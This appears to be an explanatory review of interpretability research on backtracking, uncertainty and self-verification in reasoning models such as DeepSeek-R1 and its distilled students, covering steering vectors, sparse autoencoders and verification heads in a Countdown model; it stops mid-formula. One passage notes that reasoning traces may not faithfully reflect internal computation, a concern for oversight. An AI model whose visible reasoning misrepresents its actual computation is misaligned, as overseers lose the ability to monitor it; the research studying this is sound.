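# Backtracking and Self-Verification in Reasoning Models: What Interpretability Research Has Found

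## Reasoning models, their training, and the tools used to look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. A trace for a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands of words. In much of it, the model questions a step, tries out a case, redoes a calculation, or drops an approach and starts another, rather than moving straight toward the answer.

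Ordinary chat models rarely do this, and they score far lower on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Sampling GPT-4o 64 times and taking the most common answer raised its score only to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a model writing a single long trace can return to its own mistakes.

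That explanation assumes that backtracking helps the model. Interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations, investigates whether it does and what happens in the network when the model backtracks. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, so nearly all of their work is on models whose weights companies have released, which are seldom the strongest ones.

### Four behaviors in one trace

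The following invented trace shows the behaviors close together. The question is how many whole numbers n from 1 to 20 make n² + n + 1 a multiple of 7.

1. For n = 2 the expression equals 7, so 2 works.
2. Adding 7 to n does not change the remainder, so 9 and 16 work as well, which makes three numbers.
3. Hmm, I'm not sure that is all of them.
4. Take n = 4: 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, and that is a multiple of 7 too.
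5. Wait, starting from one solution misses others, so let me go through all seven remainders instead.
6. Remainders 0 to 6 give 1, 3, 7, 13, 21, 31 and 43, and only 7 and 21 are multiples of 7.
7. So n is 2, 4, 9, 11, 16 or 18, which makes six numbers.
8. Let me check the largest: 18² + 18 + 1 = 343 = 7 × 49, so it works.

Sentence 3 expresses doubt. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) call this uncertainty estimation, in which the model states how confident or unsure it is about its own reasoning. Sentence 4 is example testing, in which the model tries a concrete case against its working hypothesis (here, that 2, 9 and 16 are the only solutions). Sentence 5 is backtracking, in which the model abandons its line of reasoning and takes up another. Backtracking also covers reopening an answer already reached,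 for example if the model went back to the remainders after sentence 7.

Sentence 8 is an example of self-verification, in which the model checks its own step or answer. The check is weak because it could catch a wrong entry in the list but not a missing one, which was the mistake in sentence 2. Self-verification does not have to appear in the text. If sentence 8 were deleted, the network might still compute internally whether 18 fits.

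"Hmm" and "wait" are revision markers, words that often open a sentence of doubt, checking or backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, lists "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration. These markers are only evidence of the behavior, since sentence 4 overturns the first answer without one, and a model can write "wait" and then continue as before.

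The boundaries between these labels are not always clear. Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o assign them. In one of their sample traces, a model works on a riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map). GPT-4o labeled "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" as example testing and the next sentence, which begins "Wait, perhaps", as backtracking, although the model had arguably already dropped the idea in the first sentence. The team found both false positives and false negatives in such labels.

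### How a model learns to write such traces

All the models here begin as base models, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, imitation or both.

Zero-RL applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and rewards only outcomes that a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, in this way from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. At each training step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program scored every attempt for a correct answer and for the required format, with the thinking between two tags. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

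$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r is an attempt's reward and A is its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the words of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, with a limit on how far one step can move the model.

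This reward doesn't depend on whether an attempt includes doubt or checking, so one that wanders and backtracks before reaching the right number earns as much as one that goes straight there. If checking becomes more common during training, either attempts that contain it must end correctly more often, or it must occur alongside something else that helps.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes an open family of zero-RL models that come up in several later cases. The models were trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and simple rule-based rewards. Their responses lengthened and their scores rose, much as DeepSeek had found with its own models. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the R1-Zero recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter base model on a single arithmetic game.

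In distillation, a student model learns to predict, token by token, the reasoning traces written by a larger teacher model (tokens are words or pieces of words). DeepSeek built six such students, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples that averaged more than 5,000 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek kept only R1's correct responses. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

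Interpretability researchers have studied these R1 distilled models more than any others. They are open, small enough for a university laboratory to run, and good for their size. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by zero-RL. But the distilled models learned to backtrack from hundreds of thousands of worked examples in which R1 does so, and Venhoff and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to models that learned from rewards.

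Several developers combine the two, starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples in a conversational style, then trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a large filtered set of examples, and trained with more reinforcement learning. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on top of Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba Cloud (2025), which made the model, credits the reinforcement learning, which used rewards from rule-based checkers and a general reward model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, class QwQ-32B as mixed because its training used both methods.

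Qwen3 models were trained differently depending on their size. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the large models first imitated long traces and then went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, and a later stage merged a thinking and a non-thinking mode into one model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the flagship models through fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and is trained to bring its word probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B under fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, but if the distillation account is right, that label fits their teachers better.

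OLMo-3, a fully open family, includes models trained by both routes from the same base. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Think models went through imitation, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, while the RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The Think models learned to imitate about 2.3 million traces generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

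| Model | Starting point | Imitation of reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | none | yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5 base models | none | yes |
| R1 distilled models, 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5 and Llama models | from DeepSeek-R1 | none |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | yes | yes, after imitation |
| Qwen3-32B | its own base | yes | yes, after imitation |
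| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | their own bases | from larger Qwen3 models | in the teachers |
| OLMo-3 Think | OLMo-3 base | from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | yes, after imitation |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero | OLMo-3 base | none | yes |

"None" in the third column refers only to what developers did after pretraining. A base model's pretraining data may still have included web pages with reasoning traces, and that possibility complicates the best-known claim in this field.

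### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned to reflect on its work without anyone teaching it to. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. As an example of this reflection, DeepSeek printed part of an intermediate version's attempt to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It started over from the original equation. The printed part of the restart repeats the first squaring, so it doesn't show whether starting over helped.

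DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that suggest reflection, chosen by three experts and including "wait", "mistake", "but", "verify" and "check". The model used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden rise the "aha moment" and takes it as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

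Part of the spike may simply be due to longer responses, which give the model more chances to write "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

DeepSeek reports in its appendix that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and concludes that the base model had met "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". If so, reinforcement learning selected and strengthened something the base model could already produce. To guard against this, DeepSeek also ran zero-RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before there were any reasoning models whose output could have entered its training data. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is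 good evidence that reinforcement learning improves accuracy without such exposure, but it does not measure how often the model rechecked its work.

The claim also appears in the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, where Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during reinforcement learning. To test this claim, Kou and colleagues have since traced the word "wait" back through training data, and Venhoff and colleagues (2026) have separated what reinforcement learning adds from what imitation adds.

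### Looking inside

All these models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. Each layer's additions come from attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and learned weights determine which earlier tokens each head draws on. The feed-forward block works on one token's list at a time. The 3-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues studied has 576 attention heads.

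A list of 1,536 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for some property of the model's state, such as being about to backtrack. The usual way to find one is the difference of means:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p)$$

Here **a**(p) is the activation (the list of numbers) on example p, D₊ is the set of examples that show the behavior, and D₋ is the comparison set. Suppose a residual stream has only two entries. If the average activation is (2, 1) in backtracking sentences and (1, 1) over all sentences, the vector is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The second entry is zero because its average is the same in both sets.

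Venhoff and colleagues compared against the whole dataset in this way, including the backtracking sentences, because they had no matched examples without the behavior. This makes the vector shorter but does not change its direction. If half the sentences in the example backtrack, the other half must average (0, 1), and subtracting that instead gives (2, 0), which points the same way. A more serious weakness is that the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If most backtracking sentences open with "wait", the vector may partly represent that word. Venhoff's team therefore excluded early layers in which the vectors closely resembled the model's encoding of individual tokens.

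Other tools also read the activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from them; in the two-number example, it might learn to predict backtracking whenever the first number exceeds 1.5. The logit lens translates the residual stream partway through the network into words, as if it were the final layer's output. When Lee and colleagues applied it at the moment their model had found a correct solution, it produced words such as "success" in the late layers, although the model was about to write "this works". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features, each ideally with one meaning. It can find categories that researchers did not think to look for, but the features may depend on the random numbers used to start its training. Venhoff and colleagues cite a match rate of only about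 30% for features between two runs of a large autoencoder.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe that predicts when a model is about to give its answer might only be detecting how long the trace has become, and later layers may not use the information it finds.

Researchers test whether a direction or component affects backtracking by changing it and measuring whether the model backtracks more or less. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, while the model runs. For example, adding (1, 0) to an average state of (1, 1) produces (2, 1), the typical backtracking state. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a head's output to zero, and patching replaces an activation with the one from a different run. Strong steering can put the model into a state it would never reach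 on its own, so steering alone does not show that the model normally uses that direction. If an ablation stops the model from checking its answers, the removed component was necessary for checking in that setting, but many others may be too.

Much of the AI safety interest in this research concerns oversight. Developers can read a model's trace for signs of trouble, but Lee and colleagues point to a growing body of work suggesting that traces do not faithfully reflect the model's internal computation, and they ask whether people could monitor the internal states instead. That would require understanding the mechanisms behind doubt, checking and changes of course. The most complete accounts of mechanisms in language models come from small pretrained models, where researchers can test heads one at a time and follow a computation through most of its steps. If reinforcement learning assembles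 checking and backtracking from parts that pretraining had already built, those accounts are a reasonable place to start on a large reasoning model. If it builds new parts, they may leave out the behaviors an overseer would most want to understand. One question is therefore whether the behaviors that appear in large models after reinforcement learning have any counterpart in small pretrained ones.

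## Steering backtracking, uncertainty and example testing in distilled R1 models

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the behaviors described above in the activations of R1 distilled models, which DeepSeek trained by imitation alone. They extracted one steering vector for each behavior and used it to increase or decrease that behavior. They concluded that the behaviors are "mediated by linear directions in the model's activation space", but given their method, the experiments support only a weaker claim.

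### Labeling the traces

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning. Some tasks, such as the open-ended creative problems, have no single correct answer, but the study measured how often a model shows each behavior, not whether it answers correctly.

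After reading 100 R1 traces and 100 GPT-4o answers, the team settled on six labels: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing, initializing (restating the task), deduction, and adding knowledge (bringing in recalled facts). Self-verification has no label of its own, so a check like sentence 8 in the example trace had to go under another label. GPT-4o then split each trace into labeled pieces, using instructions that define each label in one line. The definition of backtracking is "The model decides to change its approach."

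The team compared five distilled models with five ordinary Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes on 100 of the tasks. Venhoff and colleagues report these averages:

| | Distilled models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per response | 27.6 | 14.4 |
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% |
| Uncertainty estimation | 9% | 2% |
| Example testing | 6% | 5% |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Initializing | 7% | 9% |
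| Deduction | 52% | 57% |

Multiplying the shares by the response lengths gives roughly 1.1 backtracking sentences per response in the distilled models and 0.1 in the ordinary ones. The figures are about 2.5 and 0.3 for expressing uncertainty, 1.7 and 0.7 for testing examples, and 4.1 and 3.5 for adding knowledge. The distilled models therefore recall facts about as often per response as the ordinary ones, and the share drops only because their responses are longer. The ordinary models had further training after pretraining, so the comparison does not cover base models.

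### Extracting a vector and choosing a layer

The team extracted vectors from three of the distilled models, Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B. For each labeled piece of a trace, they averaged the residual stream over up to ten tokens of the piece and the token just before it. They included the earlier token because a transformer predicts each token from its state at the previous one, so whatever leads the model to write "Wait" must already be present at the period that ends the previous sentence. But that token is only one of several in the average, so the vector mostly reflects the model's state after it has processed its own "Wait".

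Subtracting the average over the whole dataset gives a candidate vector for every layer. The team then rescaled each one:

$$\mathbf{u}^{\text{norm}}_{\ell} = \mathbf{u}_{\ell}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_{\ell}\rVert}$$

Here **u** is the candidate vector at layer ℓ, **ā** is the mean activation over all tokens at that layer, and the double bars denote length. The rescaled vector keeps its direction but has the same length as the mean activation, which makes vectors for different behaviors comparable. Rescaling also changes the steering strength. In the earlier two-number example, the backtracking vector (1, 0) has length 1 and the mean activation (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the rescaled vector is (1.41, 0). Adding it to the average state gives (2.41, 1), which overshoots the typical backtracking state of (2, 1).

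To choose a layer, the team needed to know where each vector most affects the model's next token. The direct method, activation patching, takes a new run of the model each time to measure how much some quantity L changes. Here L was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Repeating this for every behavior, layer and labeled piece would take a very large number of runs. Attribution patching estimates the result instead:

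$$\Delta L \approx \mathbf{u}_{\ell}^{\top}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{a}_{\ell}}$$

The gradient on the right gives the rate at which L changes as each number in the activation changes. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce it for all layers at once. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.2) and the vector is (1.41, 0), the estimated change is 1.41 × 0.3, or about 0.42. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly, so it is accurate for small changes but may not be for a vector as long as the mean activation. The calculation also needs a reference distribution other than the model's own prediction, because the KL divergence of a prediction from itself has a slope of zero, but the paper does not specify one.

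For each behavior, the team averaged the absolute value of this estimate over all the labeled pieces and chose the layer with the highest average. They excluded token-like early layers, which they found in only one of the two models they checked, Llama-8B.

| Behavior | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Uncertainty estimation | 12 | 18 | 29 |
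| Example testing | 12 | 15 | 29 |
| Adding knowledge | 12 | 18 | 24 |

The score doesn't include the sign of the change, so it shows that a vector affects the next token but not whether it makes backtracking more likely, which only the steering test could show.

### Steering on 50 new tasks

Venhoff and colleagues added or subtracted each vector while the models worked on 50 tasks not used to extract the vectors, and GPT-4o labeled the results. In all three models, adding a vector made its behavior more common and subtracting it made the behavior less common. They show the effect sizes only in a bar chart without printed values.

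The paper's one full example steers adding knowledge in Qwen-14B on a question about the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the vector added, the model explained suits, combinations and the hypergeometric distribution at length, and correctly counted 39 cards that are not hearts. With the vector subtracted, the response shrank to eight short pieces, and the model counted 27 non-hearts. That mistake would lower the answer from 13.8% to 9.5%. A single example cannot show that the steering caused the mistake, but it does give a reason to measure accuracy as well as behavior.

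Venhoff and colleagues measured how distinct the directions are using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored low. Backtracking and uncertainty had a moderate positive similarity in both models compared, which fits with models often expressing doubt just before they change course. The comparison covered initializing and deduction but only three of the four steered behaviors, leaving out example testing. They argue that their steering results show backtracking and uncertainty to be "fundamentally different mechanisms", but their chart gives only the effect of each vector on its own behavior. To separate the two, they would have to show that the backtracking vector leaves uncertainty roughly unchanged.

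### Does the model use these directions?

The steering results show that pushing the model along a direction is enough to change how often it backtracks, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Subtracting the vector makes backtracking rarer, but this doesn't settle the question either, because subtraction does more than remove the signal. In the two-number example, it moves the backtracking state from (2, 1) to (0.59, 1), past the average state. A better test would remove only the part of the activation along the direction and check whether backtracking stops.

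Different directions can also have the same effect. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), directions for confidence and for commitment to an answer both steer the probability of words like "wait", although their average cosine similarity is only 0.028. But *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that random noise makes "Wait" only slightly more likely, and that a backtracking vector taken from a base model has a much larger effect.

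The steering study uses GPT-4o's labels both to build the vectors and to evaluate them. If GPT-4o tends to label any sentence that opens with "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only makes the model write "Wait" more often would pass the test. Using human labels for the evaluation, or counting how often the model switches method, would deal with this problem.

Responses also stopped at 1,000 tokens, while the reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to train these models averaged more than 5,000. The vectors therefore come from the early parts of traces. The study provides little evidence about later backtracking, such as when a model reaches an answer after 4,000 tokens and then reconsiders it.

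A difference of means always produces a vector, even when the examples have little in common. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), such vectors steer reliably when the activation differences for individual examples point in similar directions and the two sets of activations are well separated. Otherwise, a single direction probably fits the behavior poorly. Venhoff and colleagues don't report how similar the directions are or how well the activations separate, but their consistent results across three models suggest that the vectors fit well enough to change how often the behaviors occur.

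Changing how often a model backtracks is easier than making it backtrack at the right moment. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer from scratch on written-out searches in an arithmetic game, with an explicit BACK token for returning to an earlier state. A program can work out whether the target is still reachable from any state, so they needed no labels from another model. By the end of the trace, their probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering along the directions they found changed how often the model used BACK but barely changed its accuracy. On 256 test problems, one of the best settings corrected five answers and spoiled four. Even a vector optimized directly to make correct answers more likely corrected five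 and spoiled three. The model is tiny and never learned ordinary language, so the result may not carry over to distilled R1 models, but it is a reason to doubt that controlling backtracking is enough to control reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for reasoning behaviors without choosing the labels first. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one on layer 19 of the distilled Llama-8B, using equal parts ordinary chat and R1 reasoning traces. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, about 85 of which are active on a typical token, and it accounts for 84.2% of the variation in the activations.

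The team still needed a way to pick out the features that concern reasoning, and they used words. They chose ten words of doubt, reflection and exploration that are much more common in R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems. They then scored each feature:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = s_i^{\text{near}}\cdot H_i^{0.7} - s_i^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

s is the feature's share of all feature activation, measured once near the ten words (from two tokens before to three after) and once everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words. A feature that responds only to "wait" has an H of 0 and cannot get a positive score, so the score excludes detectors of a single word but not detectors of a whole family of words.

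The team manually inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They amplified each of the 46 in turn and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The team then ran further tests on the best nine and on one feature that shortened responses. Amplifying one feature raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 correct answers out of 30. The average trace became slightly shorter, so longer thinking can't explain the gain. Picking the best of 46 features also favors those that scored well by chance, especially on MATH-500, where the team made the selection.

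Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continued its training in stages that introduced the distilled model and reasoning traces. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity to some feature in the new autoencoder was at least 0.7. None of the 46 features appeared in the base model on ordinary text, and 4% appeared in it on reasoning traces. Once both the distilled model and the traces had been introduced, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on which came first. The traces contain many instances of "wait", so a feature that only detected the word should have appeared in the base model too. However, at least 40% of the features were missing even at the final stage, where all of them should have appeared, so the method misses many features. The team acknowledges that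 fine-tuning may also rotate a feature's direction enough to put it below the threshold.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the words that usually come with it. They first argue that the features may respond only to the words, because a sparse autoencoder is penalized for every active feature. For example, the activations in reasoning text might contain a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the trace of the word "wait", and a varied part of equal total strength spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue survives at 0.8 while nearly all of the varied part disappears, and most of the reasoning is lost with it.

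Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including the autoencoder that Galichin's team had trained. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active. For the distilled Llama-8B, the figure was 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other, or 46% and 25% counting only large effects.

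The remaining features depended on more than single tokens. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each of these features detects and then write two kinds of counterexample, ordinary text that activates the feature and paraphrased reasoning that doesn't. None of the 248 features they examined passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

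This is strong evidence against inferring a feature's meaning from the text in which it is most active, but weaker evidence that the models have no internal representation of reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, and the result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many features of undisputed meaning would survive the same search. Ma and colleagues selected their candidates differently from Galichin's team, so their result does not settle what each of the 46 features represents. They also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features. The same doubt applies to the difference-of-means vectors, which can also pick up wording.

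Part of the trouble may be that an ordinary autoencoder works on one token at a time, while backtracking is a property of a step. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that encodes what each step adds to the text before it. The experiments used two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. On grade-school problems, a classifier using the autoencoder's features correctly judged whether a step was right 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 74% for the better token-level method and 70% for a naive baseline. On harder problems the token-level method did slightly better, with 87% against 83% to 86%.

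Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, ran the distilled Qwen-7B in two modes. In one it wrote its usual trace, and in the other they forced it to leave the thinking section empty and answer at once. They trained a separate autoencoder for each mode. When the model was thinking, one feature accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest token activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It was active on phrases like "Wait, let's see" but also on the digits of running calculations. Without thinking, the strongest feature responded mainly to mathematical formatting.

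Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the three most active thinking features, one at a time. Suppressing one of them made responses more than five times as long and much more repetitive, and added 34 revision markers and similar phrases per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing the dominant feature also made responses about five times as long, but removed 19 such phrases per 1,000 tokens. In all three cases, the model almost never produced a properly formatted final answer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as fragile coordination among specialized features. It may simply be that removing any very active feature damages the model, and that "wait" no longer indicates backtracking when the text is looping. Suppressing equally active features unrelated to reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

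All of these experiments used distilled models or models without reasoning training. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two autoencoders for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers found backtracking features there too, but R1 was harder to steer. Steering failed from the first token and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Pushing some features too hard made R1 return to its original behavior before its output eventually became incoherent. The researchers guess that R1 detects the disturbance to its internal state and corrects for it, though they had not investigated this systematically. If they are right, vectors that work at a fixed strength in distilled models may not work the same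 way in models trained with reinforcement learning.

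## The parts that check an answer in a small model trained on an arithmetic game

A steering vector acts on the whole residual stream, so it can change a behavior without showing which components produce it. Lee and colleagues studied individual attention heads and neurons, on a task narrow enough that they could guess in advance where the model would check its answer. Among studies of reasoning models, theirs comes closest to describing a circuit, the chain of components that carries a computation from input to output.

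### A model that writes every trace in the same form

In Countdown, the player gets three or four numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic, using each number once, to reach a target. Lee's team trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on this game alone by zero-RL. (Qwen base models improve at Countdown under this kind of training, while some other base models barely do.)

In the paper's main example the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. The trained model tries one combination per line and ends each line with a verdict in parentheses:

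| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Correct result | Verdict the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

The model did not write this way from the start. Lee's first working note on the project, *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), shows a trace from early in training, a loose paragraph of subtractions and multiplications with no fixed place for a verdict. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's outputs, which developers usually consider a defect. Here it left a single format, so the researchers know the exact token by which the model must have finished its check. Unlike Venhoff's team, they also don't need another model to label the traces.

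Training on Countdown doesn't always produce such a format. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a Countdown model that had almost stopped writing out its search. Given 261, 278, 194 and 229 and a target of 406, it wrote only that 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406 (the correct result is 504) and then repeated a closing tag 44 times, leaving no written check to study.

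The table's first row contains a mistake. The model took 40 − 14 to be 10, so it got −10 instead of 6. The verdict is still right, because the check only compares the number the model wrote down with the target and does not test the arithmetic that produced it. In another of the paper's traces, a similar mistake made the model miss the solution. Given 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, it began with 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but miscalculated it as 113 and wrote "not 46".

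### From the target to the verdict

Because the target is in the prompt, a transformer can check a result by looking back at it. Lee and colleagues therefore examined where the attention heads were looking at the moment the model had just written a correct result. Each head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. The team kept the heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target, and 33 of the model's 576 heads qualified. All but one are in layer 22 or earlier, out of 36 layers. (An earlier version of the paper counted 25, and that figure survives in the appendix of the revised one.)

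The paper calls these previous-token heads because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, when the model has just written 28, they attend to the 28 in the question. Elsewhere, the name usually refers to heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one.

The next stage is in the feed-forward blocks. In Qwen2.5 these are gated linear units, with 11,008 neurons in each layer. Each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream **x** and multiplies them:

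$$m_j = \sigma(\mathbf{g}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{output of the block} = \sum_j m_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here **g** and **w** are the neuron's two sets of input weights, m is its activation, and **v** is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, scaled by m. The function σ, called SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. Suppose **g** is (1, 0), **w** is (0, 1) and **v** is (0, 0.5). If **x** is (2, 1), the activation is about 1.76 × 1, and the neuron adds (0, 0.88). If **x** is (−1, 1), the activation is about −0.27, and the neuron adds (0, −0.13), a small vector in the opposite direction.

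To find the neurons related to the verdict, the team first trained a probe on each layer's residual stream. The probes read the stream when the model has written its result and is about to write the opening parenthesis, one token before it has to choose between "this" and "not". With 327,680 training examples, their accuracy on held-out examples usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. The labels are the model's own verdicts, so the probes predict what the model is about to write rather than whether the equation is correct. The miscalculated 87 − 38 − 3, for example, would count as a "not".

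Each probe supplies two directions, one for "this" and one for "not". In each layer, the team picked the 50 neurons whose output vectors lie closest to each direction, a total of 3,600 of the model's 396,288 neurons. Many of these vectors have an obvious meaning when translated into words with the logit lens. One in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", one in layer 30 promotes "correctly", and one in layer 26 promotes words for "failed" and "not enough". The vectors with readable meanings are mostly in the second half of the network. The words for success tend to be English and the words for failure Chinese, probably because Qwen's pretraining text contains a lot of both languages.

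The target-reading heads are mostly in earlier layers than these neurons, so the heads could be what activates them. Lee and colleagues tested the link using the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For a head A, let M be the matrix that converts the state of the token it attends to into what the head adds to the residual stream. The score is

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\mathbf{g}_i M)\cdot(\mathbf{w}_i M)$$

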